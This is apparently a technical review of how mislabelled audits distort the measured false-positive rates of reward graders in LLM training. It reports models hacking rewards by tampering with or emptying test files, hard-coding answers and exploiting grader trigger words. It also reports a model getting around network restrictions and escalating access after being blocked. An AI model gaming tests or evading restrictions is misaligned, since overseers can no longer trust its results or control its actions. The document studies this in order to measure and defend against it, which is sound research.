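The auditor's "hacked" group contains 90 hacks and 198 sound outputs. Grader B passes 4.5 of the hacks and 196 of the sound outputs, so its measured false-positive rate is 200.5 / 288, or 69.6%. Grader A's measured rate is 68.4%, so a developer who picks the grader with the lower rate would pick Grader A, which is the worse grader.

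In this group, sound outputs outnumber hacks by 2.2 to 1, so each percentage point a grader gains on sound outputs cancels 2.2 points of improvement on hacks. Grader B's four-point gain on sound outputs therefore outweighs its five-point gain on hacks, and B measures worse than A. With the same labels, B would measure better than A if hacks made up more than about 1.7% of outputs.

The measured rate can also make a harsh grader look better than it is. A grader that passes 20% of hacks and only 70% of sound outputs is worse than A on both counts, yet its measured rate would be lower, at 54.4%. The measured rate would also mislead a developer who tries to repair A by making it fail the outputs that the audit lists as false positives. Only 9 of those 197 outputs are hacks, so a grader that learned to fail all of them would reject about 21 sound outputs for every hack it caught.

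Youden's index, *J*, is a better basis for comparison, and here it equals *t* − *f*. A perfect grader has a *J* of 1, and a grader that treats hacks and sound outputs alike has a *J* of 0. Grader A's true *J* is 0.85 and grader B's is 0.94.

Imperfect labels shrink the index, but by the same factor for every grader tested on the same audit set. In the "hacked" group, contamination raises the pass rate from *f* to *f* + *wJ*, where *w* is the mislabelled share. In the "sound" group, it lowers the pass rate from *t* to *t* − *vJ*, where *v* is the share of that group that is really hacked. The measured index is the difference between the two:

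measured *J* = (1 − *w* − *v*)*J*

Here *w* is 68.75% and *v* is only 0.1%, so the factor is 0.31. The measured *J* is about 0.26 for grader A and 0.29 for grader B, which is the correct order. This comparison works only if the label errors are unrelated to either grader's verdicts. *J* also cannot show which of two graders catches more hacks, because it gives a point of *f* the same weight as a point of *t*.

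### Following one grader through training

Training changes how often the model produces hacks. Suppose hacks rise from 1% to 10% of outputs while the grader and the labelling procedure stay the same.

| | 1% of outputs hacked | 10% of outputs hacked |
|---|---|---|
| True false-positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Measured false-positive rate | 68.4% | 24.2% |
| True share of passes that are hacked | 0.11% | 1.2% |
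| Measured share of passes that are hacked | 2.1% | 3.0% |

Ten times as many hacks now earn reward, but a developer watching the measured false-positive rate would think the grader had become almost three times better at stopping them. The true share of passes that are hacks has risen elevenfold, while the measured share has risen by less than 50%.

This trend could hide a real decline in the grader. For the measured rate to stay at 68.4% as hacks become ten times as common, the true rate would have to climb from 10% to 63%. Any smaller rise in the true rate would look like an improvement.

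Conversely, if a developer finds a way to discourage hacking and hacks fall from 10% of outputs to 1%, the measured false-positive rate rises from 24% to 68%. The developer might conclude that the remaining hacks are unusually good at fooling the grader and abandon a change that worked.

Gupta and Joshi advise measuring a grader at both the start and the end of training. If outputs that should fail are rare at either point, label errors alone can make the two measurements differ, so a reader also needs the prevalence of such outputs and the label error rates at both times.

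### Why training depends on Youden's index

Youden's index also scales the learning signal in training, and the reason lies in how each reward compares with the group's average.

Suppose a share *s* of a large group of answers to one prompt is sound. Sound answers pass at rate *t* and hacks at rate *f*, so the average reward is *f* + *sJ*. A sound answer's expected reward is (1 − *s*)*J* above that average, and a hack's is *sJ* below it. With a perfect grader, these gaps would be 1 − *s* and *s*, so the grader's errors multiply both by *J*. For example, if half of the answers are sound, grader A's average reward is 0.525, and the expected rewards of sound answers and hacks are 0.425 above and below it, instead of 0.5.

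Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this does over a whole training run. They model a prompt's answers as a mixture of good and bad ones and let training shift the mixture gradually. If *x* is the share of bad answers, it changes at the rate

d*x*/d*time* = −*η*(*J*/*σ*)*x*²(1 − *x*)²

where *η* is the learning rate and *σ* the standard deviation of the rewards. When *J* is positive, the bad share shrinks towards zero. When *J* is zero, it stays put on average, and when *J* is negative, the bad answers take over. Noise that leaves *J* above zero therefore slows learning without changing where it ends up. By their estimate, a *J* of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps needed.

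That estimate is rough because noise also changes *σ*. When only 1% of answers are bad, grader A's expected advantage gap between good and bad answers is 36% of a perfect grader's, not 85%, because its wrongful fails make the rewards much more variable. Rad and colleagues' formulas show the same slowdown late in training. The share of bad answers falls in inverse proportion to the square of the number of steps if the grader never fails a good answer, but only in inverse proportion to the number of steps if it sometimes does.

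Gupta and Joshi tested the theory by training a small language model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to write Python programs while corrupting its rewards. Accuracy rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted. But two graders with the same *J* were not equally good. At a *J* of 0.3, the model reached an accuracy of 16.0 when most of the errors were wrongful fails and 14.6 when most were wrongful passes. Both were below the 20.8 it reached with clean rewards, so slower learning can lower final accuracy in a training run of fixed length.

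### Correcting rewards with the wrong index

If noise shrinks the learning signal by a known factor, a developer can try to scale the signal back up. Replacing each reward *r* with (*r* − *f*)/*J* gives sound outputs an expected reward of 1 and hacks 0, as a perfect grader would. Gupta and Joshi review two methods of this kind, by Cai and colleagues and by El Mansouri and colleagues. Developers have to apply the correction after the step that compares each answer with its group, because that step would undo any fixed shift or rescaling applied earlier.

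The correction needs *f* and *J*, which are usually estimated from the audit. For grader A, *J* should be 0.85, but the audit gives about 0.26. Dividing by the audit's value makes the correction about 3.2 times too strong. The correction is also calculated as if the grader usually passed hacks. As a result, the average hack would earn −2.2 instead of 0, while the average sound output would still earn about 1.

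The model still learns in the right direction, because the measured index has the same sign as the true one. But the error acts like a learning rate 3.2 times too high, and it multiplies the variance of the updates by about ten. Many training setups also penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. Relative to the inflated reward, that penalty would have less than a third of the weight the developer intended.

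The problem is much smaller when the false-positive rate is measured over all incorrect answers. If 40% of outputs should fail, the same grader and labels give a measured index of 0.77, and the correction is only about 11% too strong.

Dividing by a small index *J* also magnifies every other mistake in the estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this for a related task, in which a language model judges whether other models' answers are correct and researchers use the judge's error rates to correct the models' scores. Errors in those rates are multiplied by 1/*J* in the corrected scores, and the variance grows with 1/*J*². Measuring the judge's error rates once and reusing them for every model can mislead, because a judge can be far better at grading one model than another. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a demanding exam benchmark, the judge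 Mistral Large had an index of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B.

Using one model's error rates for both models then produced a confident estimate that the less accurate model was better. In Fiedler's simulations, correcting with shared error rates could also leave a comparison further from the truth than the judge's raw scores did. A developer who measures a grader's *J* on one model's outputs and uses the grader to train another model takes the same risk.

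Even with accurate error rates, the gains are modest. Cai and colleagues' simpler correction uses only the rate of wrongful fails, estimated during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small checking model. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised scores from 20.4 to 31.2 when the researchers injected wrongful fails tied to the answer's format, but by only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real graders' errors. In another study, the correction failed even with the true error rates, because the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes and so were not random.

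### One exploit can matter more than the rate

*J* describes training well when errors are random. Some models can tolerate a lot of this noise. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems even though the researchers had flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions. With clean rewards it reached 75.9%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although its *J* of 0.4 predicted only slower learning.

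A systematic error that the model can learn to trigger is more dangerous. In controlled arithmetic tasks, researchers built a grader that wrongly passed any answer containing the word "python". The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean grader. When the trigger was opening the answer with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. Graders can also fail this way without being sabotaged. One model trained against a language-model judge learned to produce little except "Thought Process:", which made up 94% of its outputs.

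Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that whether a model can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs. In Zhang's experiment, an example of the milder case, leaky Python tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on held-out problems almost unchanged. The wrongly passed programs didn't become more common over 800 steps.

The running example shows how an average can hide this difference. A true false-positive rate of 10% could mean that every kind of hack has a one-in-ten chance of passing, or that 10 of the 100 hacks use a trick that always works and the other 90 never pass. In the first case, any hack earns far less than honest work, and training discourages it. In the second, the trick earns an expected reward of 1, while a sound output earns only 0.95. For that trick alone, *J* is −0.05, and training favours it over honest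 work. Both graders have the same overall *f* and *J* and, with the same labels, the same measured rate of 68.4%.

The evidence for this conclusion is strong but narrow. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Only seven studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or with a few models.

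### Training on the audit itself

Some methods use the gold labels in training, so label errors affect the model directly. Moya and colleagues, who proved that training records alone cannot reveal which passes are hacks, also propose a correction that uses audits. At each step, the method audits some accepted answers and estimates which change to the model would make hacks more likely. It removes the part of that change that would affect the overall acceptance rate, then moves the model in the opposite direction to the rest. Since their grader never rejects a correct answer, fewer hacks at a steady acceptance rate must mean more correct answers.

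The researchers tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, which had to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a rule. The grader checked only the final pair. Each prompt included a hint with the right final pair but at least one mistake in the other digits, so the model could hack the grader by copying the hint. Before reinforcement learning, the model was right 30.5% of the time. After 20 rounds of ordinary training, the grader accepted 99.4% of its answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited every accepted answer and applied the correction, 97.2% were correct. Auditing a quarter of them gave 95.2%, with an average of 72 audits per run. A simpler version without the step protecting acceptance learned more slowly at first but did just as well by the end.

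All those audits returned the true label. Moya and colleagues exclude systematic label errors from their proof that partial audits give an unbiased estimate, and leave training with limited, imperfect audits to future work.

Their formulas suggest that purely random label errors would cause limited harm. With the running example's error rates, the audits would push against 90% of the hacks and mistakenly against 2% of the correct answers. When acceptance stays fixed, pushing against correct answers is the same as pushing towards hacks, so the net push would keep its direction and 88% of its strength, although individual updates would be noisier. Errors tied to a particular kind of answer would not cancel out. If the auditor always mistook one unusual but correct method for a hack, the correction would train the model to avoid that method.

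Even random errors would inflate the audit's count of hacks. At the end of the fully audited runs, 97.2% of answers were correct and 1.7% were hacks. An auditor with the running example's error rates would label about 3.5% of accepted answers as hacks, but more than half of those answers would be correct. A developer using that count to decide when to stop would think hacks were about twice as common as they were.

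## How rare are reward hacks, and how often are gold labels wrong?

The running example assumes that 1% of outputs are hacked and that the auditor wrongly labels 2% of the sound ones as hacked. Researchers have published many real hack rates, but with different denominators and definitions of a hack. They have published far fewer label error rates, and most of those combine false alarms and misses.

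### Measured hack rates

In 2025, METR found that o3 hacked in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks, and in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run. The possible reasons METR gave for the difference include that o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench and that the RE-Bench tasks may be harder.

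The HCAST figure is probably too low. METR had another model read the HCAST runs and report suspected hacks, which staff then checked by hand. On a set of RE-Bench runs by an older model, the same kind of monitor missed one of three hacks that METR had found by inspecting unusually high scores. If the HCAST monitor also missed a third of the hacks, the true rate was about 1%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the company sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.6 summarised them and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour, and researchers reviewed some of the results. The model tried to get around network restrictions and download data that would let it shortcut the task in about 0.05% of episodes, and succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes. The screening tool also flagged about 0.2% of episodes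 because the model had escalated its access after being blocked, for example to recover information that the task deliberately hid. These figures cover particular tricks, so the share of episodes with any kind of hack could be higher.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports circumvention of restrictions in under 0.01% of completions during monitored internal use. One task can take many completions, so the rate per task would be higher. Neither card's figures can be used directly as *p* for an audit of one grader. An average over all of training can also hide single environments where hacking is routine, like the RE-Bench task that o3 hacked every time.

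In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks that could be solved honestly but offered shortcuts, such as a file of precomputed answers next to the input data. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Given the number of runs, the true rate behind a measured 0% could be as high as 1.3%. DeepSeek-V3 has the same base model as R1-Zero but got most of its later training from worked examples instead of reinforcement learning, and its exploit rate was only 0.6%. On harder versions of the tasks, the rates rose to 1.8% for Sonnet 4.5, 1.2% for Opus 4.5 and 22.3% for R1-Zero.

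*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested three commercial coding agents on 154 hard programming problems. The agents hacked between 0.7% and 2.1% of the time on the 145 problems with sound tests. The other nine problems had faulty tests that rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. The agents hacked between 22% and 44% of the time on those nine.

Hacks can also be common when a model can easily tamper with its grader. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by Qwen3-8B, a small open model that could edit the test file in some of them. About 20% of the attempts contained a shortcut. In their reinforcement learning experiments, strong penalties from a shortcut detector cut the share of passing solutions that relied on cheating from 82–91% to 1–5%. In Thaman's experiments, protecting the scoring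 files and adding checks to the tasks cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. Defences therefore push hack rates towards the range where label errors do the most damage.

### Measured label errors

Gabor and colleagues are among the few to report enough to work out *a* and *b* separately. They had GPT-5 judge 308 programs by two of the coding agents and compared its verdicts with human review. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 3 sound programs, so *a* was about 1%, and it missed 2 of 12 hacks, so *b* was 16.7%. (The counts in their other tables imply 11 hacks, which would make *b* 18%.)

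These averages combine two groups of problems with very different error rates. On the 290 programs for problems with sound tests, GPT-5 made one false alarm and no misses, so *a* was about 0.35%. On the 18 programs for faulty problems, it made two false alarms and two misses, so *a* was close to 20%. The miss rate is a minimum because the reviewers read the programs that some detector had flagged but only spot-checked the rest, where they could have overlooked hacks.

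Gabor and colleagues also quote figures from METR's evaluation of GPT-5, in which the model hacked in 18 of 789 runs, or 2.3%. METR's monitor had a false-alarm rate of 4.6% and a miss rate of 16.7%. Gabor and colleagues suggest that METR's false-alarm rate is higher because its tasks are more complex, or because its instructions to the monitor do not exempt crude but honest attempts.

The 6% false-positive rate that Thaman reports is the mislabelled share *w*, though a reader could easily mistake it for the false-alarm rate *a*. Thaman used a set of fixed rules to flag exploits in the logs, then checked 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones by hand. Three of the 50 flagged runs were sound, which is where the 6% comes from. The false-alarm rate is much lower. On average, the rules flagged 4.6% of each model's runs, and 6% of those is about 0.3% of all runs.

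A *w* of 6% does not carry over to models that rarely hack. If the rules also wrongly flagged 0.3% of DeepSeek-V3's runs, half of its 0.6% exploit rate would be false alarms. One reason to suspect this is that in all three false alarms, the model had listed a directory's contents without using the hidden data there, and looking at hidden data is the main exploit recorded for most of the models with low rates. But the rules flagged no runs from the two Claude models, so the false-alarm rate must vary from model to model.

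Thaman found no missed exploits among the 50 unflagged runs, but this gives little information about *b*. The result is compatible with exploits in up to about 6% of unflagged runs. Since the rules flagged only 4.6% of runs, they could have missed more than half of all exploits.

A low flag rate limits how high the false-positive rate can be. Anthropic's screening tool flagged 0.2% of Mythos Preview's training episodes for escalating access, so it cannot have wrongly flagged more than about 0.2% of the episodes without that behaviour. That would be excellent by the standards of the other studies. But the flags could still be mostly right or mostly wrong, because the behaviour is as rare as the flags.

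### A blind audit with nine disagreements

Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label most of their data. An outside annotator then relabelled 305 outputs without seeing GPT-5.4's labels, using a language model to help read the code. The annotator disagreed with the existing labels on 9 outputs, or 3%.

That 3% is not an error rate for the whole dataset, because Jiang and colleagues took a fixed number of outputs from each category instead of sampling at random. For instance, the sample includes 60 cases of test tampering and 25 read-only outputs that the judge had called honest but wrong, although the second group is several times larger in the data. ("Read-only" means that the model could not edit the tests.)

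Weighting the categories by their real sizes gives a rough estimate of both error rates. In seven of the nine disagreements, the judge had called an output a shortcut and the annotator had not. All seven came from tasks with editable tests. In the dataset's test split, the judge labeled about 2,500 outputs from such tasks as shortcuts, nearly all of them involving changes to the tests. The annotator rejected 4 of the 60 test-tampering labels. At that rate, about 165 of the 2,500 would be false alarms, or 0.5% of sound outputs.

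The other two disagreements were shortcuts that the annotator found among the 25 read-only outputs labelled honest but wrong. There are about 13,400 such outputs, so a rate of 2 in 25 would mean about 1,070 missed shortcuts, or 12% of all shortcuts. The overall error rate is still about 3%, but it combines an *a* of 0.5% with a *b* of 12%. The estimate of *b* is very uncertain because it is based on two outputs that Jiang and colleagues describe as borderline.

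### Slips

Only two of the nine disagreements were plain mistakes by the judge. It called a program hard-coded because the program always printed the same answer, but that answer was right for every input.

Mistakes in the labelling procedure can affect far more outputs. Jiang and colleagues at first sent the judge only outputs that passed the visible tests or changed the test file, and that contained at least 20 characters of solution. They then checked 1,000 outputs they had not sent to the judge and found 104 shortcuts. In 99 of these, the model had emptied or gutted the test file without writing a solution, so the length rule had excluded them. The initial filter had also excluded failed attempts to hard-code answers. Correcting both problems added 8,413 shortcuts, so the original labels had missed about a quarter of the 34,273 shortcuts eventually found.

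Fixed rules can also cause false alarms. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) combines eleven public datasets of reward hacking. For one of them, it labels an output as a hack exactly when the test file that the model rewrote is missing a particular line of code, which checks that the model's solution uses the right numbers. If a model kept the check but wrote it differently, its output would still be labelled a hack.

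### Broken references

Some labels are wrong because the task is broken. On one of the faulty problems Gabor and colleagues found, many answers were valid but the tests accepted only one, chosen arbitrarily. An agent could hardly pass without hard-coding that answer or changing the tests. Two of GPT-5's three false alarms came from programs that calculated the correct answer and then hard-coded the number of decimal places the tests required.

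Such defects also reach the training of leading models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month that April. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed its monitors' warnings as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training longer.

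The 10% is a share of environments, and many of the defects would not affect an auditor's labels. But an auditor who relies on an environment's own tests or reference solution inherits any mistakes in them. Suppose every environment supplies the same number of outputs, and in one environment out of 50, a bad reference solution makes every sound output look hacked. This alone would produce the 2% false-alarm rate in the running example.

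Even good reference tests are poor labels for hacking. Gabor and colleagues hid some tests from the agents and found 14 programs that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. Human review found that 7 were hacks, 4 were honest programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case, and 3 used a shortcut that fell short of hacking. An auditor who labelled all 14 as hacks would mislabel 50% of them.

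### Disputed definitions

The other seven disagreements in the audit by Jiang and colleagues were about what counts as a shortcut. In five, the model had changed the expected outputs in the test file or made the file invalid, and the annotator did not consider this a shortcut. In the other two, the program treated one visible test input as a special case. A second careful reading, which would catch a slip, would not settle these cases.

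METR had a similar problem with a task to solve programming contest questions. The agent often assumed that the answers were stored somewhere in its environment and wrote code to read them, but there were none. METR counted this as reward hacking because the model might have learned the habit from hacking during training, but conceded that it is unclear whether looking for nonexistent answers is cheating. Under the definition used here, the agent's output would arguably not count as hacked, because the agent found nothing to exploit.

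How reward hacking is defined can change the hack rate tenfold. On the 145 problems with sound tests, Claude Code hard-coded test answers in 3 programs. In another 30, it used what Gabor and colleagues call a heuristic solution, such as solving small cases properly and returning a fixed answer for large ones. They count these as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking. If a developer agreed with them but the auditor labelled heuristic solutions as hacks, 30 of the 33 programs in the auditor's "hacked" group (91%) would not be hacks by the developer's definition, even if the auditor made no labelling mistakes under the broader definition.

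### Putting the two numbers together

METR's GPT-5 figures come closest to giving both rates for the same runs. If the monitor's error rates apply to the 789 runs, the monitor would correctly flag 15 of the 18 hacks and wrongly flag about 35 of the 771 other runs. About 70% of the flagged runs would then be mislabelled, slightly worse than in the running example. METR has staff check the flagged runs, so this figure describes an auditor who used such a monitor's verdicts as gold labels without further review.

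The next table applies two labellers to hack rates from different studies. One labeller has the error rates of the GPT-5 judge in *EvilGenie*, and the other has those of METR's monitor. Both miss 16.7% of hacks. The measured rates are for the running example's grader, whose true false-positive rate is 10%, and assume that label errors are unrelated to the grader's verdicts.

| Hack rate | *w* if *a* = 1% | Measured rate if *a* = 1% | *w* if *a* = 4.6% | Measured rate if *a* = 4.6% |
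|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (Mythos Preview, network workarounds) | 96% | 92% | 99% | 94% |
| 0.7% (o3 on HCAST) | 63% | 64% | 89% | 85% |
| 2.3% (GPT-5 on METR's tasks) | 34% | 39% | 70% | 70% |
| 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) | 7% | 16% | 25% | 32% |
| 30% (o3 on RE-Bench) | 3% | 12% | 11% | 20% |

The running example's assumptions are therefore realistic for a capable model on tasks that are not especially easy to exploit. When hacks make up 0.7% of outputs, most of the outputs that either labeller marks as "hacked" are sound. But on RE-Bench, an auditor with the better labeller would measure a false-positive rate close to the true one.

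The values of *a* are uncertain. The 1% comes from three false alarms among about 296 sound programs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 2.9%. At a hack rate of 0.7%, this range alone would put *w* between 25% and 83%.

### What an agreement rate can and cannot establish

Published checks usually report how often two sets of labels agree, without separating *a* from *b*. An overall error rate can still be useful if it comes from a random sample of the outputs being audited.

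When labels are wrong more often than outputs are hacked, more than half of the "hacked" group is sound. Let *e* be the share of all outputs that are mislabeled. If every error is a false alarm, the group contains all the real hacks, which are a share *p* of all outputs, and sound outputs that make up a share *e*. So *w* is *e* / (*e* + *p*), which is more than half when *e* exceeds *p*. If one of the errors is a miss instead, the group loses one real hack and one sound output. Because it had more sound outputs than hacks, the sound proportion rises, so *w* is at least *e* / (*e* + *p*) for any mix of errors. In the running example, *e* is 2.08% and *p* is 1%, so *w* must be at least 67.5%. The actual figure is 68.75%.

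If *e* is smaller than *p*, the same expression gives an upper limit on *w*. For example, if labels are wrong for 0.5% of outputs and 1% of outputs are hacked, *w* is at most one third. It is zero if every error is a missed hack.

This reasoning fails for the sets on which researchers usually measure agreement, because hacks are far more common there. In a set that is half hacks, the overall error rate is the average of *a* and *b*. An error rate of 3% could mean that *a* is 6% and *b* is zero, or the reverse. At a prevalence of 1%, *w* would be 86% in one case and zero in the other.

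Most of the datasets that Quan and colleagues combined are about half hacks by design. Humans verified the labels in some datasets, and a language model or a fixed rule verified them in others. The labels in one dataset, which supplies 1,605 of the 5,021 outputs in their main evaluation of hack detectors, were not verified. Quan and colleagues warn that less reliable labels may make detectors look worse on a dataset even if its hacks are no harder to spot.

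Many researchers report Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two labelers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. Jiang and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, label 107,035 outputs, and it agreed with the first judge on 95.9% of them, a kappa of 0.90. We can't tell from these figures which judge was wrong about the other 4.1%, or how often both made the same mistake.

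Kappa also depends heavily on prevalence. For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) had a language model write realistic coding sessions with and without hacks. Three software engineers reviewed the sessions and accepted about 81%, rejecting more in subjective categories such as making code needlessly complex. The final set has 268 hacked sessions and 249 benign ones. Kappa was 0.776 on whether a session contained a hack, which many researchers would consider good agreement.

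In a set that is half hacks, a kappa of 0.776 means that two reviewers agree about 89% of the time. If their errors are independent and equally common in both directions, each reviewer is wrong about 6% of the time. If only 1% of the outputs were hacks, the same two reviewers would still agree about 89% of the time, but their kappa would be 0.12. About 86% of the outputs that each reviewer labelled as hacks would be sound.

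## What happened when apparent rare cases were checked one by one?

In two studies, researchers could check every apparent rare case because there were so few. One study was about wrong programs that earned reward in training, and the other was about votes by non-citizens in a US election survey.

### Wrong programs that earned reward

Zhang, whose experiment with leaky Python tests is described earlier, also audited the false positives from training. A small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, trained on 250 MBPP exercises in five separate runs, and the original tests determined the reward. Zhang counted the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger MBPP+ test suite as false positives. The original tests were therefore the reward grader, and MBPP+ supplied the gold labels, although these labels mark wrong programs rather than hacks.

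Zhang's preregistered design required the labels to pass a spot check before training could start, but they failed it. In a blind reading of 24 sampled false positives, 8 verdicts depended on quirks of the test suites. The scoring software agreed with the official MBPP+ software on all 24, so it did not cause the problem. A replacement check of 20 programs already classed as truly wrong overturned 6 of those verdicts. The samples came from only five exercises, chosen because they had many false positives, so 6 in 20 can't be taken as the error rate for the whole set.

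Zhang then gave up on sampling and classified all 2,821 programs under written rules, exercise by exercise. Of these, 1,342 (47.57%) were verified wrong. Most of the others had failed the larger suite for one of four reasons:

- **Defective tests.** One exercise asks for the length of the longest run of capital letters. The suite's stored answers come from a reference solution with a bug, so the stored answer for "Aaa" is 0 when it should be 1. In all, 48 of the 102 tests have wrong answers, and no correct program can pass.
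- **Invalid inputs.** An exercise on sums of squares specifies a whole number, but three tests supply decimals such as 1000000.0, which crash many correct programs. This excused all 97 of the exercise's false positives.
- **Differing conventions.** One test asks whether an empty expression has balanced brackets, which the exercise never settles. It was the only test that 60 of that exercise's 81 false positives failed.
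- **Resource limits.** Some programs were correct but too slow for the suite's large inputs.

A developer who wants fast programs might accept the suite's verdict on the last group. This choice makes little difference, because excluding the main exercise of this kind raises the verified-wrong share only to 48.85%.

The share had started much higher, at 68.84% under the first signed set of rules. Later revisions lowered it to 59.91% and then 47.57%, and about 600 programs that had counted as wrong no longer did. One person made all the rulings. Each new rule could only remove programs from the count of wrong ones. Zhang designed the audit this way so that revising the rules could not strengthen the claim that the tests were rewarding real bugs. But it also means the share might have kept falling if the search for defects had continued. The share could instead be too low if some rules removed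 programs that were really wrong.

The shares for two other small models were 45.37% (DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B) and 62.78% (Llama-3.2-1B). Zhang audited the Llama programs least thoroughly, so the higher figure may partly reflect undiscovered defects. The three results are also not independent evidence about the labels, because all three models trained on the same 250 exercises with the same defective tests.

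### The false-alarm rate behind the audit

Calculating a label false-alarm rate from these counts requires the right denominator. Zhang gives the false positives as 8.82% of "rewarded" outputs in one passage and 8.82% of all outputs in these runs in another. Only the second description fits the other figures. If 2,821 is 8.82% of all outputs, there were about 32,000 outputs. The original tests passed about 58.8% of them, or 18,800, and 2,821 is 15% of that. This matches Zhang's report that false positives stayed between about 14.5% and 15.2% of rewarded outputs during training.

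Of the 18,800 programs that passed the original tests, about 16,000 also passed the larger suite. If all of these were sound, along with the 1,479 that the audit did not verify as wrong, then the larger suite rejected 1,479 of about 17,470 sound programs. That makes *a* about 8.5% among passed outputs, more than four times the rate in the running example. On the same assumption, about 7.1% of passed outputs were wrong, which puts these labels just past the break-even point, where half of the flagged group is sound.

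An auditor who trusted the larger suite would therefore report that 15% of rewarded programs were wrong, about twice the audited figure. A shallow review would have missed this overstatement. Zhang notes that counting every program that failed under generous limits as wrong, without checking the suite for defects, would have given 2,694 wrong programs instead of 1,342. The same calculation would then have put *a* at only 0.8%.

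The 8.5% applies only to programs that passed the original tests. Zhang did not audit the roughly 13,000 that failed, so the audit cannot give a corrected false-positive rate for those tests.

### Errors that recur by task

The 95% interval around the 47.57% runs from 36.4% to 60.5%. If the 2,821 programs were independent, the interval would be much narrower, from about 45.7% to 49.4%.

But the programs are not independent. A defective test rejects every correct program for its exercise, in every training run. The 97 programs for the sums-of-squares exercise were all excused for the same reason, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 97. If that ruling had gone the other way, the overall share would have risen by 3.4 percentage points. About half of the false positives also came from just 18 of the 250 exercises.

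Zhang therefore calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling whole exercises, which shows how much the result depends on which exercises were in the set. This interval is as wide as one from about 66 independent programs. The much narrower intervals for the other two models (such as 43.2% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-Coder) reflect only differences between training runs on the same exercises, so they leave out this uncertainty.

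Clustering also affects the estimate itself. Zhang writes that the alternative estimates fall within two points of 47.57%, but two of those listed do not. Leaving out the programs that the audit could not resolve gives 49.81%, just outside that range. Averaging the verified-wrong share over exercises, with each weighted equally, gives 80.8%. In a typical exercise, most false positives were real bugs, while the false alarms were concentrated in a few exercises with many programs. This makes sense because a broken test can turn every correct answer into a false positive, while a real bug appears only when the model writes it.

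### Non-citizens who seemed to vote

The Cooperative Congressional Election Study is a very large online US survey. Its staff also check respondents against voting records, with help from the data firm Catalist. *Do Non-Citizens Vote in U.S. Elections?* (Richman, Chattha and Earnest, 2014) used the survey to study non-citizens, who are barred from voting in almost all US elections.

Of 32,800 respondents in 2008, 339 said they were not citizens. Among these, 27 said they had definitely voted and 16 had a vote on record, but only 5 were in both groups. After adjusting for misreported voting, Richman and colleagues estimated that 6.4% of non-citizens had voted, which would mean about 1.2 million votes nationally. They acknowledged that the data would be useless for this purpose if the apparent voters were citizens who had misstated their status. They thought this unlikely because the apparent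 voters resembled other non-citizens in race, place of residence and views on immigration.

Three researchers involved in the survey, Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner, disagreed in *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys* (2015). They start with a hypothetical survey of 19,500 citizens and 500 non-citizens. Suppose 0.1% of the citizens tick the wrong box. About 19 citizens are then counted as non-citizens, and if 70% of citizens vote, about 13 of the 19 will be voters. The survey would show 13 voters among 519 apparent non-citizens, or 2.5%, even if no non-citizen had voted.

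This is the blend from the running example with different numbers. Citizens correspond to sound outputs, voting to passing the grader, and the ticked box to the gold label. Here, *a* is 0.1%, *t* is 70% and *f* is zero.

Ansolabehere and colleagues based the 0.1% error rate on respondents interviewed in both 2010 and 2012. In 2012, 105 of them said they were not citizens, but 20 of the 105 had said in 2010 that they were. People rarely lose US citizenship, and Good Authority's *Methodological challenges affect study of non-citizens' voting* (2014) reports that 8 of the 20 had previously said they were born in the United States. At that rate, 19 of the 18,878 citizens in this group would misreport their citizenship, and 13 of the 19 would be voters.

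Only four people who said they were non-citizens in either year had a recorded vote in 2010. All four had changed their answer between the interviews. Three went from citizen to non-citizen, and the fourth went from non-citizen to citizen and could have naturalised in between. None of the 85 people who said they were non-citizens both times had a recorded vote in 2010. Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that the percentage of non-citizens who vote is likely zero.

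### What the reply leaves standing

The simplest objection in *A Valid Analysis of a Small Subsample* (Richman, Earnest and Chattha, 2017) is that 85 people are too few to establish a rate of zero. In the full 2010 survey, 1.3% of self-described non-citizens had a recorded vote. If that was the true rate, a sample of 85 would contain no voters 32.2% of the time. The objection holds because finding none in 85 is compatible with any true rate up to about 3.5%.

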